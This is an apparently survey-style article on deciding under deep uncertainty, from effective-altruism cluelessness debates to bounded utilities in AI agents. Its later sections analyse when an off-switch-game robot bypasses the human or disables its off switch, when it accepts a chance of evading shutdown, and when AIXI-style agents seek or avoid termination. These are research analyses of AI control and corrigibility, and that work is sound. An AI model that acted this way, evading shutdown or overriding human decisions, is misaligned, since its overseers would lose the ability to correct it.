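|---|---|---|
| AI systems with harmful goals take over and settle space | −2 points | 0.7 |
| Benevolent people settle space | +1 point | 2 |
| Malevolent people settle space | +0.1 points | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 |

The research then changes expected value by −0.014 + 0.02 − 0.0002 = +0.0058. DiGiovanni considers any value from 0.2 to 2 plausible for the second row. With 0.2, the total is −0.0122, and it becomes positive above 1.42. He sees no reason to choose a number above 1.42 over one below it. The guesses are rough illustrations of the problem and don't measure how uncertain we really are.

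Greaves's cancelling might help with effects we haven't thought of if we had no idea whether they were good or bad, but DiGiovanni argues that we do have some information about them. Suppose a supporter of some cause discovers an unexpected way it could do harm. This may be evidence that more harms of that kind remain undiscovered, or only that people tend to notice the harms that interest them. These two considerations are not symmetrical, so the supporter has no reason to think they cancel exactly.

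This shows that symmetry can break after a discovery, but that alone is no objection to assuming symmetry beforehand. We should assign a probability of one half to heads for a coin of unknown bias until we see it land, even though we will revise that probability after the first few tosses. DiGiovanni's case is stronger when the discoveries have already been made. Anyone who has followed the debate over bednets already has reasons on one side that differ from those on the other, and so has lost the symmetry that would justify equal probabilities.

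He thinks the argument doesn't apply to everyday choices. We know how a sandwich affects the body and have eaten many without harm, so no reasonable way of filling in the details would make eating one a mistake. The same applies to a farmer who cares only about the village and has good records of the crop.

The argument doesn't imply that we should do nothing, because doing nothing also has consequences across the whole future, and we are just as unaware of those. Someone who accepts all three premises can still act out of honesty, compassion or loyalty to particular people, because these reasons don't depend on the total of all consequences. The premises lead to a missing verdict, which would become a preference for the status quo only with a further assumption such as Bewley's inertia.

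### What bounds on utility can and cannot do

Bounded utilities limit how much remote consequences can matter. Suppose a donation does a known good worth 1, and its unforeseen effects shift a probability of at most δ from some futures to others. If the best and worst futures differ in utility by D, those effects can raise or lower expected utility by at most δD. Donating therefore has the higher expected utility whenever δD is below 1.

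If utility is measured in lives saved and D is 10¹⁶, the donor needs to know that δ is below 10⁻¹⁶. If D is only 10¹⁰, the donor needs to know only that δ is below 10⁻¹⁰. A smaller D therefore makes the case for bednets easier to defend, but the donor must then treat a future with 10¹⁶ happy lives as hardly better than one with 10¹⁰. The donor also still needs evidence about δ, which the bounds on utility do not provide.

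The midpoint rule appears to manage without δ. It takes the average of the worst and best unforeseen effects and adds the known good:

| Worst unforeseen effect | Best unforeseen effect | Average, including a known good of 1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | Donate |
| −1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | Donate |
| −1,000,000 | 999,990 | −4 | Don't donate |
| −999,990 | 1,000,000 | 6 | Donate |

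Bounds limit how large the unforeseen effects can be, but they don't show whether those effects are good or bad on balance. If the bounds are symmetrical, the known good always decides the matter, however large the unforeseen effects might be, but only because symmetry assumes that those effects average zero. Lowering the upper bound by a thousandth of one per cent reverses the conclusion, and nobody knows the best possible effect of a bednet that precisely.

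The rule also compares an act with a status quo of known value. Keeping the grain has a known value when only the harvest counts, but not once all later consequences count. If L and U bound everything that could ever happen, sowing and keeping the grain have the same range and midpoint, so the rule yields a tie. The farmer can break the tie only by bounding the unforeseen part of each act's value alone and then adding the known part, as with the sack of good cloth.

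### Tossing a coin between unranked acts

In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the competition drew 76 essays. The judges, Mogensen, DiGiovanni and the researcher Jesse Clifton, gave the first prize of $2,500 to Elliott Thornley but withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had changed their minds significantly.

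Thornley argues that someone who accepts credal sets and maximality can still justify some preferences. In the seed example, the red and white seeds are worth 10 or −10 in opposite weather, and the grain is worth −1. Levi's test ruled out the grain, but maximality permitted it. If the farmer chooses between the seeds by tossing a fair coin, the expected utility is 0 whatever the chance of a wet year, so the toss beats the grain under every distribution. More generally, under standard assumptions, if an act is not best under any distribution, some random mixture of other acts beats it under all of them.

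If we can identify even one such act, DiGiovanni is wrong to conclude that no preference is ever justified. Thornley also proposes that the agent exclude acts that are never best and pick one that is uniquely best under at least one distribution, since no other act is justifiably preferable to it.

Thornley looks for acts that are never best by comparing an act with variants on either side of it. Suppose each dollar given to a charity changes the world by the same unknown amount d, which may be positive or negative. A gift of $50 is never uniquely best, because giving $100 is better if d is positive and giving nothing is better if d is negative. But a coin toss between giving $100 and giving nothing is worth 50d on average, the same as the $50 gift. The toss is therefore only as good as the gift, and preferring it is justified only if it is better.

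Clifton further objects that being uniquely best under one distribution only weakly supports an act, since the same act may be terrible under another. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one view, while leaving to campaign for a pause in AI development might be best on another. Clifton would not let such weak support override other moral considerations, and also questions whether an agent with a credal set must prefer to randomise. One reason for doubt is that once the farmer's coin has landed on the red seed, the farmer is again comparing the red seed with the grain, and maximality again leaves them unranked.

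### Degrees of preference and the return of the midpoint

Magnus Vinding objects that under maximality, a single distribution in the credal set can prevent one act from being ranked above another. Suppose an act's expected utility ranges from just below 0 to 1,000,000, and doing nothing is worth 0. Maximality leaves the two unranked despite the large potential benefit, yet a trivial piece of evidence that raises the lower end to just above 0 produces a firm preference for acting.

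Vinding proposes that one act can be better than another to a degree. If one act has the higher expected utility under every distribution, it is fully preferable. Otherwise, he suggests measuring the degree as

CD(A, B) = (M_A − M_B)/(h_A + h_B),

where M is the midpoint of an act's range of expected utilities and h is half the width of that range. If A ranges from −1 to 100 and B from −100 to 1, the midpoints are 49.5 and −49.5 and both half-widths are 50.5. The degree is 99/101, or 0.98, so A is very nearly fully preferable.

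The sign of this measure shows which act has the higher midpoint, and its size shows the strength of the preference. For a given gap between the midpoints, wider ranges make the preference weaker. A farmer who admits every distribution over the range from −10 to 10 gets (0 − 1)/10 = −0.1, a slight preference for keeping the grain. The farmer whose expected utility for sowing ranges from −2 to 6 gets (2 − 1)/4 = 0.25, a somewhat stronger preference for sowing. The midpoint rule would lead to the same choices but would not distinguish weak preferences from strong ones.

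The measure also gives a known benefit some weight when the long-term effects are obscure. If a donation does a known amount of good d and its other effects range from −h to h, with h larger than d, the degree is d/h. If d is 1 and h is a million, the degree is one millionth. Vinding would act on such differences in proportion to their strength. He thinks the best-supported strategies are doing research that improves our estimates and building up resources that people can use later.

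Mogensen questions what a degree of preference means, since it seems that A is either preferable to B or not. Clifton doubts that the bounds of the ranges are definite enough for the formula to yield even a degree. The table of unforeseen effects supports this doubt, because a slight change in one bound reversed the sign.

Clifton also objects that adding the same background consequences to both acts can reverse the verdict. An example that Vinding discusses has four distributions:

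| | Expected utilities under the four distributions | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −1 |
| Background | −1, −1, 1, 1 | |
| A with background | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −1 |
| B with background | −1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 |

A is better without the background, and B is better once it is included, even though the choice doesn't affect the background. The storm example has the same structure, but with states instead of distributions. Vinding suggests that the reversal may be acceptable because the background does change the range of totals. This is hard for an altruist to accept, because the rest of the universe is the background to every decision they make.

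Clifton would instead compare two acts by the midpoint between the largest and smallest differences in their expected utilities. For A and B the differences are 1, −1, −1 and 1, with or without the background, so the midpoint stays at 0. But this method can rank acts in a circle. For example, three acts could have expected utilities of (1, 1, −2), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, 0, 0) under three distributions. The first then beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each by a midpoint of 0.5. Clifton is unsure whether degrees of preference must avoid such circles.

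### Acting on a best guess, or on the effects we understand

Michael Dickens, whose essay reached the judges' shortlist, defends ordinary best guesses. He argues that unawareness affects every decision, even whether to eat a sandwich, because we can't list what we have failed to think of. If experience justifies eating the sandwich, more limited experience gives weaker support to judgements about the far future. He sees a continuous range from dice through international politics to the far future, with no point at which guesses become worthless. People can also have good reasons they can't yet state, as mathematicians do when they correctly sense that an unproved conjecture is true.

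DiGiovanni agrees that the difference is one of degree. He thinks the threshold comes where the verdict depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, as it does for the whole future but not for sandwiches. Dickens replies that forecasts of international politics also depend on such choices, yet forecasters give exact probabilities and do well. This comparison is limited, because forecasters learn within months whether they were right and can correct their methods, while nobody can check a forecast of a bednet's total effects.

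The two also disagree about whether small pieces of evidence should change your view. Suppose you have no idea whether a pause in AI development would lower the risk of extinction, and 34,000 people have signed a letter in favour. DiGiovanni thinks 6,000 more signatures should still leave you with no idea. Dickens thinks your best guess should move if the number rises faster than expected. Dickens would be right if the earlier reasons balanced exactly, because the new signatures would then favour one side. So this dispute also depends on whether different kinds of reasons that we can't weigh against each other should count as equal.

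The essay that shared second prize with Vinding's instead uses bracketing, which sets aside the effects we are clueless about. Its author, writing as Impartial Partially, would compare acts from each person's point of view and ignore the people for whom the comparison is unclear. An act is then preferable if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. DiGiovanni found the defence partly persuasive but doubts that it helps with bednets, which seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

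### Acting in order to learn

An agent can sometimes reduce its ignorance by acting. *The Learning Trap* (2026), Dan Pandori's entry in the competition, tests this with computer simulations. Claude Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic, designed the simulations and wrote the essay. Pandori chose the line of argument from several the model proposed, checked the code and reproduced the results.

In the main simulation, an agent can try any of ten interventions or take a safe option worth 0. Each intervention has a fixed true value drawn from a bell curve centered on 0, so about half are harmful. Trying one gives the agent a noisy measurement of its value. Each run lasts 500 steps, with 300 runs for each kind of agent.

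| Agent | How it chooses | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| Precise Bayesian | Starts from one set of probabilities, updates it, and favours interventions that look promising or remain uncertain | about 661 |
| Free picker | Has a credal set and picks at random among the options that maximality permits | about 670 |
| Defaulter | Has the same credal set, but acts only if an intervention's lowest expected value is above 0 | 0 |
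| Random | Picks among the interventions at random throughout | near 0 |

The difference between the first two is noise, and their order changes with the random numbers. Both do well compared with an agent that knew the best intervention from the start, which would earn about 770 on average. The free picker begins with 11 permitted options and has fewer than two on average by step 100, because each trial narrows the ranges.

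The defaulter did not act in any run. Its initial range for every intervention is −1.5 to 1.5, so no intervention is certain to beat the safe option, and the defaulter never collects the evidence that would narrow those ranges. An agent using the midpoint rule at each step would also get stuck, because it acts only if the midpoint is higher than the value of the safe option, and both are initially 0.

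The agent avoids the trap by applying the rule to a plan covering many steps. Suppose the farmer can sow the new seed for one year, learn its exact value X, and then either continue or return to the grain. The first year averages 0. Each later year is worth the larger of X and 1, which averages 3.025 under the even spread. Over two years, trying the seed is worth 3.025 and keeping the grain is worth 2. With the same bounds, the rule therefore favors a trial over two years, although it favors the grain when there is only one.

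Irreversible harm weakens this argument. If any result below −6 means the plant has escaped and the farmer must endure that result every year, each later year averages only 1.225. The trial is then worth more than the grain only if the farmer's plan covers at least six years.

A second simulation removes all feedback. The agent chooses once between two acts whose values are equal and opposite, and its best guess about which is better is unrelated to the truth. Over 200,000 trials, best guesses and coin flips both averaged +0.001, indistinguishable from zero. *The Learning Trap* concedes that DiGiovanni is right about such cases. But this result follows from the set-up, because a guess unrelated to the truth can't be expected to do better than a coin flip. Defenders of best guesses would say that their guesses are at least slightly related to the truth.

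In the essay's third model, agents become aware of something new by entering an unfamiliar field. A familiar field yields 1 per step. The unfamiliar one yields 2 per step with probability p, and otherwise does a single harm of 50, after which the agent retreats. Compared with staying in the familiar field for T steps, exploring gains T if the unfamiliar field is favourable and loses 51 if it is not, which is the harm of 50 plus the 1 forgone on the step spent there. Exploring is therefore better if p is above 51/(T + 51). This threshold is 0.84 for ten steps, 0.34 for a hundred and 0.09 for five hundred.

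Suppose the agent can say only that p lies between 0.15 and 0.9. Over 500 steps, exploring has the higher expected value under every distribution in that range, so maximality favours exploring without requiring the agent to choose a single probability. An essay from the same debate, *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, similarly asks why some ways of learning should not be better justified than doing nothing, given that learning works in much the same way in many fields.

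DiGiovanni gives three replies to *The Learning Trap*. First, he never told anyone to default to inaction, so an agent who does so isn't following his advice. Second, he argues that exploring would be worthwhile only if it uncovered all the considerations that could reverse the conclusion, which is much harder than discovering some new ones. Third, he objects that we don't know T. If T could be anywhere from 100 to 500, the threshold could be as high as 0.34. Exploring is then no longer better under every distribution for an agent whose p may be as low as 0.15, so the plans are unranked again.

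Pandori accepts the first reply and treats the rest of the disagreement as an empirical one over how little we know about long-term effects and how quickly we can learn more from experience. Pandori thinks practice with short-term forecasts will make long-term ones more reliable, and asks what evidence could persuade DiGiovanni of this.

The model also depends on the harm being capped. For any fixed cap and any p above zero, exploring is worthwhile if the future is long enough. But if a harmful first contact left the agent with 0 from then on, exploring would risk T units to gain T more. The threshold for p would then be one half for every T, so an agent that could not say whether p was above one half could not rank the plans, however long it expected to live.

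## Artificial agents whose behaviour depends on the bounds

Someone who programs an artificial agent has to choose numbers for the range of its rewards, the value of options it has never tried, and the value of termination, whereas a farmer can be vague about how bad ruin would be. These numbers can determine what the agent does, much as L, U and s determine what the farmer does.

Much of the research on this concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a percept (an observation and a reward). It tries to maximise the sum of its rewards, usually giving later ones less weight.

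The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as an ideal agent of this kind. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, revises its beliefs as percepts arrive, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. There are infinitely many of these environments, so AIXI cannot treat them all as equally likely. Each environment's initial weight halves with every extra bit in its shortest description. No real computer could run AIXI, but theorists use it to study how a very capable agent would behave.

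Some of the programs that AIXI considers run forever without producing the next percept, and no general method can identify them all in advance. AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can therefore add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, the agent needs some way to value the missing 0.1.

### Termination as a reward of zero

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, after which it receives no percepts and takes no actions. They prove that an agent maximising total reward then behaves exactly as if death led to a permanent state with a reward of 0. Nobody has to program this value, because missing rewards add nothing to the total.

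Two of their theorems concern an agent that knows its true environment and always has some action whose value isn't 0:

- If rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately.
- If rewards are bounded and always negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

The proofs are short. Certain death has value 0. In the first case, some other action has a higher value, and in the second, every action that avoids certain death has a negative value.

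Suppose an agent can press either a button that yields a reward of 0.3 at every step or a button that terminates the agent. The table gives the average reward per step for each choice.

| How the designer sets the rewards | Continue | Terminate | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.3 | 0 | Continue |
| With 1 subtracted from every reward | −0.7 | 0 | Terminate |
| With 1 subtracted, including from an explicit reward for death | −0.7 | −1 | Continue |

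Subtracting the same amount from every utility should not affect a choice. The choice changes in the second row because the value of death stays at 0 while every other utility is reduced. In the third row, the value of death is reduced by the same amount, and the choice is the original one again.

Termination has the same role here as the status quo in the midpoint rule. An agent that knows only the range of its future rewards, and values them at the midpoint, would continue if the range is 0 to 1, terminate if it is −1 to 0, and be indifferent if it is −1 to 1. A programmer who picks one of these ranges for convenience therefore also determines how the agent values its own survival.

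Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might give an agent negative rewards as a safety measure, so that it would have a reason to destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so. Nobody would have to specify in advance which behaviour is too dangerous. They admit that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to end its existence would be difficult.

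AIXI's estimate of the danger can also be badly wrong, because an agent cannot learn from its own death. Suppose it gives equal weight to a safe environment and to one that kills it with 10% probability at each step. If it survives 20 steps, the weight of the dangerous environment falls to about 11%, since survival was less likely there. The agent now puts the chance of dying at the next step at about 1.1%, even if the true chance is 10%. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of this chance approaches zero along the sequence of actions it actually takes, however dangerous the environment is.

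This confidence need not extend to actions the agent avoids. If one action is always safe and another is jumping off a cliff, an agent that never jumps gets no evidence that jumping is safe. It can expect to live forever and still believe that jumping would kill it.

### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. A program that stops making predictions may just be a poor guide to what happens next. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance, so that the agent's belief becomes a credal set containing every way of assigning it to possible futures.

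They value such a belief with a Choquet integral. For a return that is never negative, this is

∫ ν(return ≥ b) db,

where b runs from 0 upwards and ν is the probability that the agent has definitely assigned. If no probability is missing, the integral equals the ordinary expected value.

Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to a return of 10 and 0.4 to a return of 4, and the lowest possible return is 2. The return is then certain to be at least 2, and the probability assigned to at least 4 is 0.9. The Choquet integral is therefore 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.5 = 6.8. Giving the unassigned 0.1 to the worst return produces the same result, 5 + 1.6 + 0.2 = 6.8. In this setting, the integral is the lowest expected value in the credal set.

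If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst case after the predictions stop is a reward of 0 forever, so interpreting the missing probability as ignorance gives the same value as interpreting it as death. The two interpretations differ when the lowest reward isn't 0, as in an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous". There, the agent chooses at each step between action 1, for a reward of 1, and action 2, for a reward of 2. After action 2, half of the probability goes missing. Successive rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

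Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. Always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3 + 2m/3, where m is the value the agent assigns to each step for which it has no prediction. Action 2 is therefore the better policy if m is above 0.5.

| How the agent values the missing probability | m | Always choosing action 2 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As death | 0 | 0.67 | Action 1 |
| As ignorance, worst case, with rewards from 0 to 2 | 0 | 0.67 | Action 1 |
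| As ignorance, worst case, with rewards of 1 or 2 | 1 | 1.33 | Action 2 |
| As ignorance, midpoint, with rewards from 0 to 2 | 1 | 1.33 | Action 2 |

Wyeth and Hutter calculate the first value and note that the third is higher. The second and third rows differ only in the lower bound on rewards, and this changes the agent's policy. The second and fourth rows have the same bounds and the same gap in the predictions, but the agent is pessimistic in one and uses the midpoint in the other. This supports Wyeth and Hutter's remark that interpreting the missing probability as ignorance "does not inherently justify pessimism". They used the worst case partly because it is mathematically convenient, since it reproduces the standard value for AIXI when the lowest reward is 0. They suggest there may instead be a justified way to rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

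The worst-case method solves the problem of shifted rewards. If a designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the worst possible reward also falls by 1, so every policy loses the same amount and the ranking stays the same. An agent with negative rewards then has no reason to seek gaps in its predictions.

Bounds alone don't guarantee that an agent has a best policy. In another of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t for taking a certain action at step t, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring utility to be continuous, so that events far enough in the future barely affect utility.

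### Optimism about untried options

An agent can also use its upper bound as the value of anything it hasn't tried. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, describe a learning algorithm that does this. In the agent's initial model of the world, every action in every state yields the highest possible reward, Rmax, and leads to a fictitious state where the agent goes on receiving Rmax. The agent then repeats the following steps:

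1. It works out the best plan for the next T steps according to its model.
2. It follows the plan and records the rewards and the states it reaches.
3. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough, it replaces the fictitious transition with the frequencies it has observed.

The plan either earns close to the best possible reward or takes the agent somewhere unfamiliar, where it learns something. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that the agent very probably achieves a nearly optimal average reward in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, the planning horizon and the accuracy required.

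A farmer who followed R-max would value the untried seed at 10 and sow it unless the grain were worth at least 10. After the harvest, the farmer would replace this assumption with evidence, unlike someone who simply assumes the best.

The upper bound also affects how long learning takes. The number of trials R-max requires before it relies on its records grows with the cube of Rmax, at least when high accuracy is required. A designer who sets Rmax ten times too high therefore makes the agent try each action about a thousand times as many times. Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that the designer knows Rmax in advance, although they believe this assumption can be removed. R-max must also be given the number of states and actions, and *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010) considers agents that lack this information.

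A more serious limitation is that R-max learns by making mistakes, so it must be able to recover from them. Brafman and Tennenholtz point out that an agent without prior knowledge can't be expected to avoid an irreversible mistake on its first attempt. They consider their results interesting mainly where every state can be reached from every other, which is not the case if a plant can permanently overrun an island.

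In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study the extreme case in which rewards have no lower bound. In each round, the agent sees a new situation and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it has already learned. Committing yields a reward of at most 1, but the reward can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works in familiar situations, and similar situations yield similar rewards.

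They prove that an agent that always commits in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. Suppose the reward for committing is 1 minus the situation's distance from familiar ones, and the distance is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on, as in the St Petersburg game. The expected distance and the expected loss from committing are then both infinite. If no reward could be lower than −1,000, the expected loss would be only about 10, and the agent could make up for it later. This is why bounded rewards permit bold exploration in standard learning theory.

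Liaw and Plaut's algorithm explores only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and stops committing where the evidence shows committing is harmful. The region is larger if the agent will act for longer. If the situations come independently from a fixed distribution, the agent's average loss per round relative to the best choices approaches zero. But they prove that no algorithm can guarantee this if every situation is very unfamiliar. The agent can't find out whether committing is safe without risking catastrophe, so it may miss a benefit in every round by abstaining.

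### Pessimistic agents that ask for help

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that selects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

Such an agent would explore too little on its own, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a person or a policy known to be safe. When the agent's worst-case value is 0, the lowest possible, it always asks the mentor to act. It may also ask when the mentor seems likely to do much better. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks for help approaches zero.

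The main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that hasn't happened before, even if the designers can't describe the event. The proof uses an imaginary copy of the true world in which all rewards fall to 0 as soon as the event occurs. Until then, the copy makes the same predictions as the true world, so the agent can't use the evidence to rule it out. If the copy is among the agent's models, causing the event has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

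The probability that the agent respects precedent in this way is at least 1 − (1 − β)/w, where w is the copy's initial weight. If w is 1%, this lower bound is 90% when β is 0.999 and zero when β is 0.99. The proof applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent also resists unprecedented benefits. Cohen and Hutter have no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind.

A pessimistic agent can still do better than its mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

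*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes related agents that average over some models and treat others as possible without giving them probabilities. For the second kind, they use the model least favourable to each policy. The agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) follows an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar states and asks a mentor for help elsewhere. It aims to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would.

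The farmer's original figures show how these approaches differ:

| Approach | Value of the untried seed | Choice if the grain is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| R-max | 10 | Sow the seed |
| Midpoint rule | 0 | Keep the grain |
| Worst case | −10 | Keep the grain, or ask a mentor |

R-max suits an agent that can undo its mistakes and has time to use what it learns. An agent that could do irreversible harm has better reason to assume the worst, especially if it can ask someone who knows more.

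### What asking is worth in the off-switch game

How much an agent gains by asking also depends on its bounds. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an act whose utility for the human is U. It has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U.
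- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the act and wait. The human then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

A human who decides correctly allows the act when U is above 0 and switches the robot off when U is below 0. Asking therefore yields the larger of U and 0, so it is never worse than the other options. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

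Suppose the robot spreads its belief about U evenly from −a to b, where a and b are both positive. The expected utilities are:

- (b − a)/2 for acting,
- 0 for switching itself off,
- b²/(2(a + b)) for asking, which is the value of an act with an exit worth 0.

| Range for U | Act | Switch off | Ask | Gain from asking over the next best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
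| −2 to 10 | 4 | 0 | 4.17 | 0.17 |
| −10 to 2 | −4 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| −20 to 20 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Asking is worth a²/(2(a + b)) more than acting, because it lets the robot avoid the harmful cases. When the lower bound rises from −10 to −2, those cases become rarer and milder, and the gain falls from 2.5 to 0.17. It would be zero if the lower bound reached 0.

A small loss of time can then determine whether the robot asks. Suppose asking takes time worth 0.5. With an upper bound of 10, the robot should ask only if the lower bound is below about −3.7. A designer who assumes that nothing worse than −2 can happen would therefore build a robot that bypasses the human, even if the true worst case is −10.

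Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern for a robot whose belief follows a bell curve. The robot's incentive to ask rises as the curve gets wider and falls as its average moves away from 0 in either direction. They conclude that an agent that is uncertain about its objective has a reason to accept human control.

However, a designer can set the bounds too wide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a robot that can observe its customers' preferences only imperfectly produces the most value for them when it is exactly as uncertain as its evidence warrants. Making it more uncertain strengthens its incentive to ask but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

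The analysis also treats the human's decision as the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its off switch, gather information from it and then decide for itself.

### When the human makes mistakes

Asking loses its advantage if the human's decision does not depend on U. A human who switches the robot off at random gives it no information about U, and the robot does at least as well by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

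We can add mistakes to the example with an even spread by supposing that the human makes the right decision with probability q and the wrong one otherwise. Asking is then worth

(qb² − (1 − q)a²)/(2(a + b)),

and it is the best option only if q is above m²/(a² + b²), where m is the larger of a and b. For the range from −10 to 10, the human only has to be right more than half the time. For the range from −2 to 10, the human has to be right more than 96% of the time, because the robot's own best guess is already good.

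Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, criticise an earlier version of the game for representing an irrational human as someone who minimises utility. The calculation above is open to the same objection, since people seldom choose the worse option when a lot is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more plausible model, in which the human allows the act with probability

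1/(1 + exp(−U/k)),

where a larger k means more mistakes. If k is 2, the human allows an act worth −2 about 27% of the time, but an act worth −10 less than 1% of the time.

For the range from −10 to 10, this human's modest error rate lowers the value of asking only from 2.5 to about 2.19, so the robot should still ask. For the range from −2 to 10, the same error rate makes asking worth about 0.15 less than acting, so the robot should switch from asking the human to bypassing them.

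For a bell-shaped belief with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the incentive to ask:

σ² × (average responsiveness of the human) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

Responsiveness is how much more likely the human becomes to allow the act as U rises. If responsiveness isn't positive on average, the robot has no reason to ask. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to every kind of belief and pattern of human error and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

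Benavoli and colleagues let the robot learn the human's utilities from observed preferences. They prove that if the human is only roughly rational, the robot will stay under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about those utilities. They also show that a person forced to choose between options they can't compare may choose differently on different occasions, which will look irrational to the robot. The robot could then mistake the person's inability to compare the options for poor judgement and see less reason to ask them.

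One proposal is to give shutdown instructions absolute priority over a robot's other tasks, so that no benefit could justify disobeying them. This places disobedience infinitely far below every other outcome, which violates the continuity condition.

If the robot's other utilities are bounded, a large enough finite penalty can stop it from choosing any act that is certain to evade shutdown. If those utilities run from −10 to 10, for example, a penalty of 25 is enough because it exceeds the whole range. But the robot would still accept a 1% chance of evading shutdown for a gain of 0.3, since the expected penalty is only 0.25. Giving shutdown absolute priority would prevent this, but the robot would then give up any amount of useful work for the slightest reduction in that chance. If every useful act carried some tiny chance of interfering with shutdown, the robot's other tasks would hardly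 influence its choices.

### Language models and unknown probabilities

Nobody sets explicit utility bounds for a typical language model, so researchers have to infer its attitude to uncertainty from its answers. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) adapted Ellsberg's choice in *Sparks of Rationality*. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unknown mixture. The researchers varied the prize and recorded how often each model chose the urn with the known mixture.

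The models were mainly small ones with publicly available weights, and most chose the urn with known proportions nearly every time. One exception was choosing based on the order of the options. The paper describes the overall result as "near-complete ambiguity aversion", a stronger aversion than people usually show.

The models were less cautious when the probabilities were known. In a separate test, Tak and colleagues offered a choice between a certain sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble with a stated 30% to 70% chance of winning. The gamble's expected value was 5% to 15% above or below the certain sum. Qwen3-4B switched sharply to the gamble as its expected value overtook the certain sum, at least when the model reasoned before answering. The model therefore chose more like someone who considers the worst case when probabilities are missing than like someone who applies the principle of indifference.

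A model might also choose the known urn every time because it treats the urns as equally good but always breaks ties in favour of the known one. Researchers could distinguish this from a real aversion to unknown probabilities by slightly raising the prize for the unknown urn, which would break a tie but not overcome the aversion.

The preference is also easy to influence. Tak and colleagues tried to make Qwen3-4B act as if it were sad, because earlier research found that sadness makes people less averse to unknown probabilities. Describing the emotion in the prompt made the model choose the known urn slightly more often, but altering its activations made it choose that urn less often, especially when the prizes were large.

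Tak and colleagues also tested whether the models could rank any two options and counted answers such as "incomparable" as failures of rationality. Someone who accepts maximality would object that such an answer can be correct. *Sparks of Rationality* therefore measures how well the models conform to expected utility theory, which isn't the same as how well they handle ignorance.

In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) measured how closely a model's choices follow expected utility. The method assumes that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(κ × EU), where EU is the option's expected utility and κ is the model's sensitivity. If κ is 0, the model chooses at random. If two options differ by 0.1 in expected utility, the model picks the better one 73% of the time when κ is 10 and 99% when κ is 50.

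He tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024, on insurance claims and on urns with three levels of ambiguity, collecting 300 choices in each condition. He also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. He detected a systematic effect of temperature on sensitivity in only two of the four combinations of model and task.

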